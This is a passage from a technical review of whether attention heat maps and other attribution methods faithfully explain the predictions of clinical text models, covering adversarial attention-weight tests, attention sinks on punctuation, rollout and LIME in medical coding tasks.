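They compared three models built on BERT. One is an ordinary classifier. Another is the same classifier with a sentence added after the transcript, "Patient has diagnosis", followed by a mask token. The third, called DAPF, has the same added text but predicts by filling in the masked word. DAPF was the most accurate on the 48 test transcripts, at 83% against 81% for the other two. These are the scores for words that integrated gradients ranked as evidence for dementia, averaged over five seeds:

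| Model | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Classifier with added text | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| DAPF | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |

For DAPF, restoring the words that supposedly indicated dementia made the model less likely to predict it. The sizes of these effects are hard to compare between models, but a negative effect is a failure whatever its size. The classifier with the added text did not have this problem, so the wording of the prompt is probably not the cause. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the problem comes from predicting through a masked word, where the transcript, the prompt and the candidate answers may interact in ways that scores for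 single words cannot capture.

Masking the top-ranked words lowered the classifiers' predicted probabilities, as expected, but only slightly. In the ordinary classifier, masking the top 50% of words lowered the probability less than masking the top 5% did, which is odd if the extra words were also evidence for dementia. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde treat the 50% condition as a stress test, because masking that much text may affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to the words' importance. They ranked words only by attribution score, with no random ranking for comparison, so it is unclear whether a fall of 0.03 is larger than masking the same number of random words would cause.

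## Changing the attention weights to see whether the prediction changes

Researchers can also keep the text of a note unchanged and change only the attention weights. Jain and Wallace made this test the second half of their case against attention. They argue that if a heat map shows why a model made its prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heat map highlighting other words would explain it just as well, and there is little reason to trust the first map.

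"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a negative film review that a model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The model put the most attention on "waste", from "what a waste of time". A different set of attention weights, concentrated on the word "was", produced the same probability. The two words cannot both be mainly responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one would be misleading.

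### Shuffling the weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace run the encoder once and keep every token's vector fixed. They then shuffle the attention weights among the tokens 100 times, recalculate the prediction each time, and record the median change. They measure change by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\frac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1,i}-\hat y_{2,i}|,$$

where $i$ runs over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is simply the change in probability.

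Shuffling the attention weights should make little difference when attention is spread evenly, so the informative cases are documents where one word has most of the weight. In many of these, shuffling still hardly changed the prediction.

Even when reordering the attention weights changes the prediction a lot, the darkest word in the heat map may not be the reason for the prediction. In the toy note "ciprofloxacin for urinary infection", the median change in probability over all 24 orderings of the weights is 0.22, so the weights clearly affect the prediction. But the heat map is darkest on "infection", while the prediction depends on "ciprofloxacin". A small change in this test is still evidence against a heat map.

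### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles may miss alternatives that a deliberate search would find. Jain and Wallace therefore look for "adversarial" weights that differ as much as possible from the original ones without changing the prediction. They measure the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\frac12\sum_t\alpha_{1,t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{1,t}}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t\alpha_{2,t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{2,t}}{m_t},\qquad m=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}.$$

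It is zero for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.69$, when the two sets have no token in common. For original weights $\hat\alpha$, the search looks for $k$ alternatives at once:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}}\ \sum_{i}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)})$$

subject to $\mathrm{TVD}\le\epsilon$ for each alternative. The second sum keeps the alternatives different from one another. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, a gradient-based optimizer does the search with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit, and the result for each document is the largest divergence among the alternatives that stay within it.

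Such weights are easy to find for the toy note:

| Token | Original | Two weights swapped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ciprofloxacin | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.175 |
| for | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.825 |
| urinary | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0 |
| infection | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Probability of the code | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The swap changes nothing because "urinary" and "infection" contribute equally per unit of weight. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) makes the general point that moving weight between positions with equal values leaves the output unchanged. The adversarial weights instead double the weight on "ciprofloxacin", which makes up for the loss of the other two words, and put the rest on "for", which contributes nothing.

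Across Jain and Wallace's datasets, many documents had alternative attention weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum. The weights were only slightly harder to manipulate in documents where one weight dominated.

### The exception for patients with diabetes

One clinical task did not follow this pattern. When the model predicted that a discharge summary had the code for diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only weights close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. For summaries without the code, they again found very different weights that gave the same prediction.

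That asymmetry makes sense, because a note with no sign of diabetes has no decisive words for the permutation to move attention away from. It also matters for medical coding, where a model rejects nearly all of its thousands of codes for each note. An average over every code would mostly reflect these rejections. Coders see highlights only for the codes the model suggests, so the permutation test is more relevant when researchers run it only on those codes.

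### Attention weights from logistic regression

Jain and colleagues repeated both tests in their study of five clinical prediction tasks. For all three encoders, alternative weights left predictions unchanged in a large majority of cases. In one intensive-care record, adversarial weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

They also tried replacing the attention weights with scores from a logistic regression on word counts. If $\beta_w$ is the regression's coefficient for word $w$, the new weights are

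$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp|\beta_{w_t}|}{\sum_s\exp|\beta_{w_s}|},$$

so words that count strongly for or against the outcome get the most weight, regardless of context. Jain and colleagues either swapped these weights into a finished recurrent model or trained the model with them from the start. The table gives the area under the ROC curve:

| Task | Learned attention | Swapped in after training | Used from the start |
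|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The improvements for surgery may be noise, since the test sets contain only 48 knee patients and 75 hip patients with complications. Jain and colleagues conclude that the swap does little harm on most tasks, even though the new weights often differ considerably from the learned ones. The swap does the most harm on the 25 conditions, where the area under the precision-recall curve falls from 0.58 to 0.48. That curve plots the share of flagged patients who have a condition against the share of patients with the condition who are flagged, so the area under it is more sensitive to false alarms when a condition is uncommon. Training with the new weights from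 the start brings the area back up to 0.56.

This is a less demanding test than the adversarial search, because the logistic-regression scores also favour predictive words. It shows that a recurrent model can perform about as well with a different but sensible set of weights, but not that it can do so with arbitrary weights.

### Whether attention weights are free to change

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within the year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their first objection is that attention weights can't be chosen freely, because a trained component computes them from the text and the rest of the model learned alongside that component. Jain and Wallace bypass the component and search for new weights separately for each document, so they never show that any actual model would produce those weights.

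In the toy note, the scoring vector $u=(-5, 0.345)$ would produce the adversarial weights. But a model would have to apply the same $u$ to every other note and still predict well. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their adversarial weights may be unlikely given the model's attention parameters.

The objection shows that the adversarial heat map does not describe how the trained model works, but a more basic problem remains. If the prediction would have been the same with the weight elsewhere, it did not depend on where the weight was.

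### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that an attention map is only one possible explanation of a prediction, so finding another does not refute it. They add that alternatives are bound to exist when a model reduces a 179-word film review, with a weight for each word, to a single number.

Jain and Wallace had anticipated this. They accept that a document may support several explanations, but argue that the model should then highlight all of them. Which view is right depends on how the explanation will be used. If a note mentions hypertension three times, a coder needs only one mention to approve the code, but someone trying to predict how the model would behave without that mention needs to know about the other two.

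The objection also holds only if the alternative words are real evidence. It applies when weight moves from one mention of hypertension to another, but not when it moves from "infection" to "for". The adversarial search counts both as successes because it doesn't check which words receive the weight.

Developers still use this defence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites it to support a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The paper also removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the predictions change, which supports its highlights better than the argument alone.

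### Whether the task needs attention at all

If a model performs just as well without learned attention, its insensitivity to altered weights is no surprise. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by training models whose attention weights are always uniform. The scores are F1:

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia, acute or chronic | 0.938 | 0.899 |
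| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News, world or business | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the last two tasks from their later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Those tasks therefore don't count as evidence against attention in general, but a heat map for a model trained on them would still explain very little. The two clinical tasks are the better test because learned weights help most there.

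Equal performance can also mean that the learned weights were already nearly uniform. In *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026), fixing the weights at uniform values changed performance by at most 0.36 points across six comparisons, and the learned weights were close to uniform. It therefore helps to report how concentrated the learned weights are along with the baseline.

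### How much weights differ between training runs

Jain and Wallace did not show how much attention weights normally vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models with different random seeds and compared their weights with those of the original. For film-review sentences, the weights were stable across seeds, so adversarial weights that differed greatly from the original were unusual. For patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone produced quite different weights, which makes finding different adversarial weights less impressive.

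The comparison shows that the adversarial search exaggerated the problem for some notes, but it doesn't rule the problem out. If retraining moves the highlight, as it also did in Edin and colleagues' coding models, a user has reason to doubt any single heat map.

### Training the whole model as an adversary

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each document, the new model $a$ minimizes

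$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\sum_t\alpha_{a,t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{a,t}}{\alpha_{b,t}},$$

where $b$ is the original model. The sum is another measure of divergence, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on attending differently. Unlike the separate searches, this produces one set of parameters that has to work for every document.

It succeeded to a considerable extent. One adversary for diabetes had an F1 of 0.775, the same as the original, with an average divergence of 0.409. For anemia, F1 was 0.942 at a divergence of 0.481. (For comparison, a diabetes model trained only to imitate the predictions diverged by 0.098.)

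When the divergence was increased further, to 0.646, F1 for diabetes fell to 0.690, below the 0.706 of uniform weights. Attention was much easier to manipulate for film reviews, with an F1 of 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. The drop for diabetes came mainly from patients who have the disease, in line with Jain and Wallace's exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated in real models, but much less than the separate searches had suggested.

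### Using the weights to guide a simpler model

The adversaries raise the question of whether their weights are as informative as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple model that processes each word on its own, without any context, and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. If the weights pick out informative words, this model should predict well. It had the following F1 scores:

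| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. For diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the recurrent model's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's. But that adversary, with $\lambda=0.001$, had already dropped to an F1 of 0.690 itself, and it was more divergent than the adversary that matched the original model's F1 of 0.775.

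The comparison is cleaner on film reviews. The adversary there was as accurate as the original model, at 0.905, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's attention weights. The adversary's encoder had presumably carried information from the useful words to the positions that received the weight. The simple model reads each word alone, so it could not benefit from this.

This result supports both sides. Ordinary training put the attention weight on informative words, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argue. But a model can be just as accurate while highlighting words that are poor clues on their own, so accuracy doesn't indicate whether to trust the heat map. The guide test measures how informative the words are in general, not whether the recurrent model relied on them.

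Anemia is an exception, with scores of 0.931 for the original weights and 0.932 for the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of patients with chronic anemia in the data and to a few telling words that an adversary can't easily avoid. They also note that the adversarial weights for anemia were closer to the original, with a divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 for the other tasks. That gap seems too small to explain such a different result. Another possibility is that the summaries contain several equally good clues, so very different weights can both pick out useful words. The prediction would then have two valid explanations. Comparing the words the two models highlighted would show whether this is the case.

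### Where the two papers agree

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients convincing. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks and warned researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model links inputs to outputs. Neither paper supports presenting a heat map as the reason for a prediction without further testing.

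Much of the remaining dispute is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace use it to mean that the highlighted words are responsible for the output, which is a claim about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation is well defined under this meaning. But they also consider a looser meaning that requires only plausibility. Several explanations can then coexist, and people have to judge whether each is convincing, but neither team asked people to do this.

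### Why so many weights give the same output

With $N$ tokens and vectors of $d$ entries, a change to the weights leaves the weighted average unchanged if it satisfies $d+1$ equations, one for each entry and one to keep the weights summing to one. When $N$ is larger than $d+1$, infinitely many changes satisfy these equations. For a note of 1,500 tokens with CAML's fifty-entry vectors, the weights can move in at least 1,449 independent directions without changing the average.

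Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose removing this ineffective part. They call what is left efficient attention, and it is the same for all weights that produce the same average. They calculated it for original and adversarial weights in recurrent and simpler models, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. They report that the two versions were nearly identical where the adversarial weights closely reproduced the original predictions.

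For the toy note, efficient attention is 0.08 for "ciprofloxacin", −0.01 for "for", 0.37 for "urinary" and 0.56 for "infection". The negative weight contradicts Naim and Asher's proof that efficient attention is always a valid set of weights. More importantly, making the weights unique does not make them faithful, because the heat map would still be darkest on "infection".

The method also misses some changes to the weights that don't affect the prediction. In the toy example, the adversarial weights give a different average from the original weights, (0.175, 1.75) instead of (2.49, 1.75), but the final step ignores the first entry and returns the same probability. The efficient attention would therefore differ between the two sets of weights even though the prediction is the same.

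Another option is to change how the model is trained. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) compares ordinary recurrent models with ones that have an extra training objective tying each vector more closely to its own word. On one class of the baseball and hockey task, shuffling the weights lowered an ordinary model's score by 14 points and the most strongly affected version's by 66, though the two performed almost equally well before shuffling. The extra objective also made adversarial weights harder to find, except in one outlying result for diabetes.

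### Tasks that involve a second text

Some later studies suggest that attention is more trustworthy when the model has to compare two texts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, trained models with uniform weights and found that accuracy fell by 0.8 points on film reviews, but by 41.8 points, from 75.7% to 33.9%, when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They argue that with a single text, attention merely acts as a gate that scales each word up or down, and does not reflect the model's reasoning. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) also found that the trained-adversary method did not produce different weights on question answering and sentence-pair tasks.

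The design of the sentence-pair model explains much of this collapse. Its final step receives only the weighted average of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. With uniform weights, the model cannot use the second sentence, and 33.9% is about what guessing among three answers would achieve. This result shows that attention is essential to the calculation, but not that the most-attended words are the reason for an answer.

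Medical coding belongs with the single-text tasks, because the scoring vector for each code is the same for every note. But uniform weights would force a model like CAML to predict all its codes from the same average of the note, so they could reduce accuracy more than in the diabetes task, which has only one code.

Vashishth and colleagues' results are also relevant to Wiegreffe and Pinter's first objection. Switching to uniform weights after training lowered performance on film reviews by 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 when the model was trained with them. Part of the damage from altered weights occurs because the rest of the model wasn't trained with them, which is one reason that swapping in logistic-regression scores after training did more harm than using them from the start.

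### Tests on transformers

Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter. A transformer has many attention units, called heads, which each compute their own set of weights and pass information between words throughout the network. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT, a transformer, performance fell substantially even on single-text tasks.

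*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) made a milder change, replacing the weights of every head with that head's average over many texts, so that the pattern no longer depended on the text. Across BERT and two related transformers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, performance on six tasks fell by 8% on average, and better models lost more. Many heads attend mostly to neighbouring words or to fixed marker tokens, and averaging preserves both patterns. RoBERTa's score for recognizing names fell from 0.92 to 0.89 with the averaged weights, and to 0.55 when each token could attend only to itself. The model needed to mix information between words, but the mixing often did not need to depend on the text.

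How much a transformer needs learned attention depends heavily on the task. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers whose attention weights were random and fixed from the start. These models classified the sentiment of reviews slightly better than standard transformers (92.56% against 90.55%), but did far worse at looking up the value paired with a given key (11.24% against 100%). Medical coding probably involves both kinds of work. "HTN" supports a hypertension code almost by itself, while "no evidence of pneumonia" requires the model to connect the diagnosis with the words that rule it out.

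Transformers also adapt to altered attention if training continues after the change. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in a small language model with fixed averages. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by about 0.7% when they made the change between 25% and 60% of the way through training, and by 8.2% when they made it at the end. They chose the heads whose patterns varied least between texts. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase, so the result depends on which heads are fixed.

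In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya tried to change the behaviour of trained language models by shifting attention towards articles, prepositions and punctuation. They thought this might help a model keep track of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models. Predictions may have got worse in the larger LLaMA model, and the effects on OPT were mixed and roughly cancelled out.

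Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence for this is limited. In OPT, the average attention weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a far smaller change than in an adversarial search. They also confirmed the shift only for tokens five positions away, but measured behaviour at distances of 40 to 90.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces individual heads with short programs that reproduce their attention patterns, then measures how the model performs. The model performed better with the programs than with the same heads removed. This method tests whether a program describes a head well enough to replace it, which is a stricter test than checking whether the head's heat map looks sensible.

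These experiments all change attention inside the transformer, but the heat map of a coding model such as PLM-ICD shows the weights of the label-wise attention step on top of it. Permuting those weights could show whether a suggested code depends on particular positions, but not which words supplied the information at those positions.

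## Why attention lands on words without clinical meaning

Label-wise attention assigns weights to the encoded vector at each position, not to the word itself. Every layer of a transformer's encoder adds information from other positions to each vector, so by the last layer, the vector at a full stop can contain information about the diagnosis in the previous sentence. If the model attends to that vector, the heat map highlights the full stop, even though the prediction came from the diagnosis.

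How far the information can move depends on the encoder. In CAML, the evidence is at most nine words from the shaded position, but in a transformer it can be anywhere in the text that the encoder processes together.

### A three-token example

This invented note consists of "has", "pneumonia" and a full stop, and the code is for pneumonia. As in the ciprofloxacin example, $\beta^\top h$ measures how strongly a vector supports the code. Before the encoder runs, this value is 8 for "pneumonia" and zero for the other tokens. The encoder leaves the vectors of the two words unchanged but replaces the full stop's vector with the average of its own vector and the one for "pneumonia". The offset $b$ is −2.

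| Token | Support before encoder | Support after encoder | Attention weight | Contribution | Probability if the token is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| pneumonia | 8 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| full stop | 0 | 4 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 0.66 |

The contributions add up to 3.8, which gives a probability of 0.86. The full stop has 85% of the attention and supplies 89% of the total, yet the code depends on "pneumonia". In the ciprofloxacin example, multiplying each weight by $\beta^\top h$ identified the decisive word. Here the full stop also has the largest product, because the calculation doesn't trace which words contributed to the full stop's vector.

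Another training run might move the diagnosis to "has" instead, and the two models could make identical predictions with different heat maps.

### Punctuation in the heat maps of coding models

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention in their coding models often favoured special tokens such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks, which make up 32.2% of the MDACE test notes but, as noted earlier, only 5.8% of the marked evidence. (MIMIC-III uses brackets and asterisks to mark removed names and dates, so a hospital's own notes would contain fewer.)

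Among ten models trained with different seeds, those with a larger share of special tokens among their five most-attended tokens had clearly lower F1 against the marked evidence and lower comprehensiveness. The link with F1 is partly automatic, since coders seldom mark punctuation. The lower comprehensiveness is more informative, because masking the brackets and line breaks should have lowered the predictions if those tokens had been clues in themselves. With only ten models, though, one or two unusual seeds could account for much of either correlation.

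With input times gradient, by contrast, the share of special tokens was closer to that in the marked evidence, varied little between seeds and did not correlate with comprehensiveness. This fits the proposed mechanism, because the method scores the input embeddings, before the encoder has moved any information.

Edin and colleagues then set the scores of all special tokens to zero. Attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2, while the F1 of input times gradient barely changed (31.6 to 31.7). The filter changes the heat map but not the model. If the model did use information at a full stop's position to predict a diagnosis, the filtered map looks better to a coder but omits that position.

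### Why retraining moves the highlight

Edin and colleagues reported that attention explanations varied about three times as much between seeds as gradient-based ones, though the ratio depends on the method. The standard deviation of F1 was 5.3 for attention, 3.2 for integrated gradients, 1.5 for DeepLIFT and 1.2 for input times gradient.

Special tokens seem to cause only part of this variation. Zeroing them reduced the standard deviation for attention from 5.4 to 3.9, which removed about half of the variance, but the result was still three times as high as the standard deviation for input × gradient. Some of the remaining variation may come from information that moved to ordinary words, where a punctuation filter cannot detect it. The problem also affects codes that the models predicted correctly, not just those they missed, with a standard deviation of 6.0 for the correct predictions.

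A few outlier training runs can change how methods compare. When Edin and colleagues repeated their tests on 242 notes, one of their alternative training methods produced much better attention highlights than it had on the original 61. They attributed the improvement to luck, because none of the method's ten new runs was an outlier.

These are all measurements, but it is a hypothesis that the encoder stores context in special tokens and that retraining changes where it does so. Edin and colleagues did not examine what the vectors at those positions contained, and they studied one architecture on notes from one hospital.

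### Stored context or spare attention

The weight on punctuation could instead have almost no effect on the model's output. Attention weights must sum to one, so some tokens receive weight even when none is relevant. Researchers call a token that collects such weight an attention sink.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied attention sinks in left-to-right language models. In a typical prompt, Llama 405B put almost 80% of its attention on the marker that begins the text. One head in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The head would copy the marker's value vector, but that vector is the smallest in the example, so attending to the marker changes almost nothing.

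Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep deep models from blending all their tokens together. When they changed one word in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma without the beginning marker. A left-to-right model cannot store a patient's diagnosis at this marker because it comes before the rest of the text, but an encoder that reads in both directions can.

Other work suggests that punctuation does hold context. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors of a single token. It did best with punctuation and words like "the", and worst with nouns and adjectives. Deleting punctuation also lowered the accuracy of four language models, by about one point on a test of general knowledge and three to five points on questions about long texts. This is weaker evidence than the reconstruction,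 because text without punctuation is also harder to parse. *SepLLM* (2024) reports that separators such as punctuation get more attention than meaningful words, and hypothesizes that each separator holds a compressed version of the segment before it.

Both groups studied left-to-right models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers diffusion language models, which read in both directions like the encoders used for coding. The sinks in diffusion models move around, often fall on whitespace or mask tokens, and have the smallest vectors in the text. This supports the idea that sinks absorb spare attention, but *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent analysis arguing that they carry structured, global information.

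The closest parallel to a coding model may be a translation model, whose decoder attends to an encoded sentence much as a code attends to an encoded note. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that 83% to 91% of this attention went to tokens without content when the model translated English into four African languages. Most of it went to the marker that ends the sentence. They recommend deleting such tokens from the analysis and rescaling the rest:

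$$\alpha^*_n=\frac{\alpha_n m_n}{\sum_k \alpha_k m_k},$$

where $m_n$ is 1 for a content token and 0 for any other. Mutisya and Mugane regard the end marker as a default target for spare attention, but they did not test whether its vector summarizes the sentence. If it does, the filter discards what the decoder was reading. In the three-token example, filtering out the full stop raises the weight of "has" to 0.67 and that of "pneumonia" to 0.33, so the darkest word is now "has".

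A simple experiment could test whether special tokens in a coding model act as attention sinks or store evidence. It would run the encoder on the full note, set the label-wise attention weights on special tokens to zero without rescaling the others, and recalculate the prediction. If the tokens are sinks, the prediction should change little. If they store evidence, the probability should fall sharply, as it does from 0.86 to 0.17 in the three-token example. The result could differ between codes, because the attention weights for a rejected code must fall somewhere even if the note contains no evidence for it, while the prediction of an accepted code has to draw on evidence from some position.

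### A correct code with a meaningless highlight

Punctuation cannot be the whole explanation, because similar failures occur without it. In *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding*, Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues (2022) removed every word without letters from the discharge summaries before training their model, HiLAT. In one case, HiLAT correctly predicted code 96.6, for tube feeding, but the published highlights come from passages about spinal metastases, difficulty taking the patient off a ventilator, antibiotics for pneumonia and discharge to a rehabilitation facility. None of them mentions feeding, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights do not explain the code.

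The note may mention tube feeding elsewhere, and the encoder may have moved that information to the highlighted words. HiLAT encodes each summary in separate chunks of 510 tokens, so the mention would have to be in the same chunk as the highlighted words.

The model could also have predicted the tube-feeding code from the ventilator passage, since patients who stay on a ventilator for days usually need tube feeding. The highlight might therefore correctly show that the model used a shortcut. Deleting the ventilator passage, and separately any mention of feeding, would show which one the prediction depends on. If it depends on the ventilator passage, the model would probably assign the same code to a ventilated patient who was never tube-fed.

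Liu and colleagues also measured how removing text affected accuracy. Keeping tokens without letters changed F1 by only 0.2 points, but removing common function words as well lowered it by 1.3 points. This could mean that function words carry context for their neighbours, but lists of such words usually include "no" and "not", which carry important meaning themselves.

### Tracing attention back through the layers

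If the encoder moves information, the obvious remedy is to trace it back. Attention rollout attempts this using the attention weights alone. For each encoder layer $\ell$, it averages the weights of all heads into a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, in which row $i$ gives the attention from position $i$ to every position. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, which carries each vector past the attention step unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, halves the sum so that each row adds up to one. Multiplying the layers gives

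$$\tilde A=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)},\qquad \bar A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)}+I\big).$$

Edin and colleagues multiplied the label-wise attention weights by this kind of matrix to get a score for each input token.

In the three-token example, the encoder has one layer, where the full stop attends entirely to "pneumonia" and the two words attend to themselves. Rollout therefore moves half of the full stop's weight back to "pneumonia". This puts the right word narrowly first, with scores of 0.475 for "pneumonia", 0.425 for the full stop and 0.10 for "has".

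Suppose the layer has a second head that works as a sink. At the full stop, it attends entirely to "has" and copies nothing, and elsewhere it has no effect. The prediction stays the same, but rollout averages the two heads as if both mattered equally. The scores change to 0.425 for the full stop, 0.31 for "has" and 0.26 for "pneumonia", so the only word that supports the code now ranks last.

On the MDACE notes, attention rollout had an F1 of 3.1, compared with 36.6 for the final attention layer alone and 0.4 for random scores. Rollout found 24% of the tokens that coders had marked as evidence, but only 1.7% of the tokens it highlighted were evidence, so it must have highlighted about 14 times as many tokens as the coders marked. Edin and colleagues did not isolate the cause. A likely cause is attention heads that carry weight but little information, and their effect would compound over many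 layers.

Rollout works in some settings. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested it on a small image transformer by deleting the parts of each image that rollout ranked highest. On one dataset, rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, compared with 0.367 for final-layer attention (lower is better). On another, rollout also beat final-layer attention, but a method that hides random parts of the image did better than both.

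Layer-wise relevance propagation also covers every layer, but it follows contributions instead of attention weights. It divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this down to the input. The total should stay the same at every layer. In the three-token example, with the attention weights held fixed, it would trace the full 3.8 back to "pneumonia", with or without the second head.

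*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared relevance propagation with integrated gradients, gradient times input and rollout in models of gene activity. Relevance propagation was the most faithful in every architecture tested. But the paper used the same test to choose the propagation rules for each architecture, which gave the method an advantage.

Tracing a prediction through every layer does not guarantee a good explanation either. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 attribution methods across ten image models and found that no existing method was reliable for every family of transformer. One common measure of faithfulness gave results indistinguishable from noise. None of these studies used clinical notes, so they leave untested whether relevance propagation would improve on attention in medical coding.

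### Uninformative words in other kinds of highlights

Highlights from methods that do not use attention can also look meaningless. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a transformer on 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each stay was longer than the median. They explained 20 predictions with LIME, and the words most often in the top ten included "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores.

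LIME hides tokens before the encoder runs, so information moving between positions cannot directly explain why it highlights words without clinical meaning. Some of these words may have affected the predictions. Deleting the top one or two tokens usually caused a sharp drop in confidence, more than deleting random tokens did. After the top three or four, further deletions changed little, so much of each top-ten list may be noise.

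Miok and colleagues also blame the broken text that LIME creates. They wrote an artificial note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME generate 500 versions with words missing. For 86 of them (17.2%), including some that were close to nonsense, the model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75. This example is hard to interpret because they do not report the model's prediction for the intact note, and a patient with chest pain is already unlike the kidney-stone patients in the training data.

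Filtering out function words, numbers and symbols left words such as "pain", "blood" and "ureteral". The filtered list is more plausible, but as with attention, plausibility does not make it more faithful. A filter that removes "no" could hide the word that reversed the meaning of a sentence.

### Swapping left and right

A highlight can fall on sensible places and still have little to do with the text. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues tested this in *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022) with GLoRIA, a model that matches sentences from radiology reports to regions of chest X-rays. For each sentence, the model's attention weights form a heat map over the image. On X-rays with the relevant regions marked, the maps identified those regions with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

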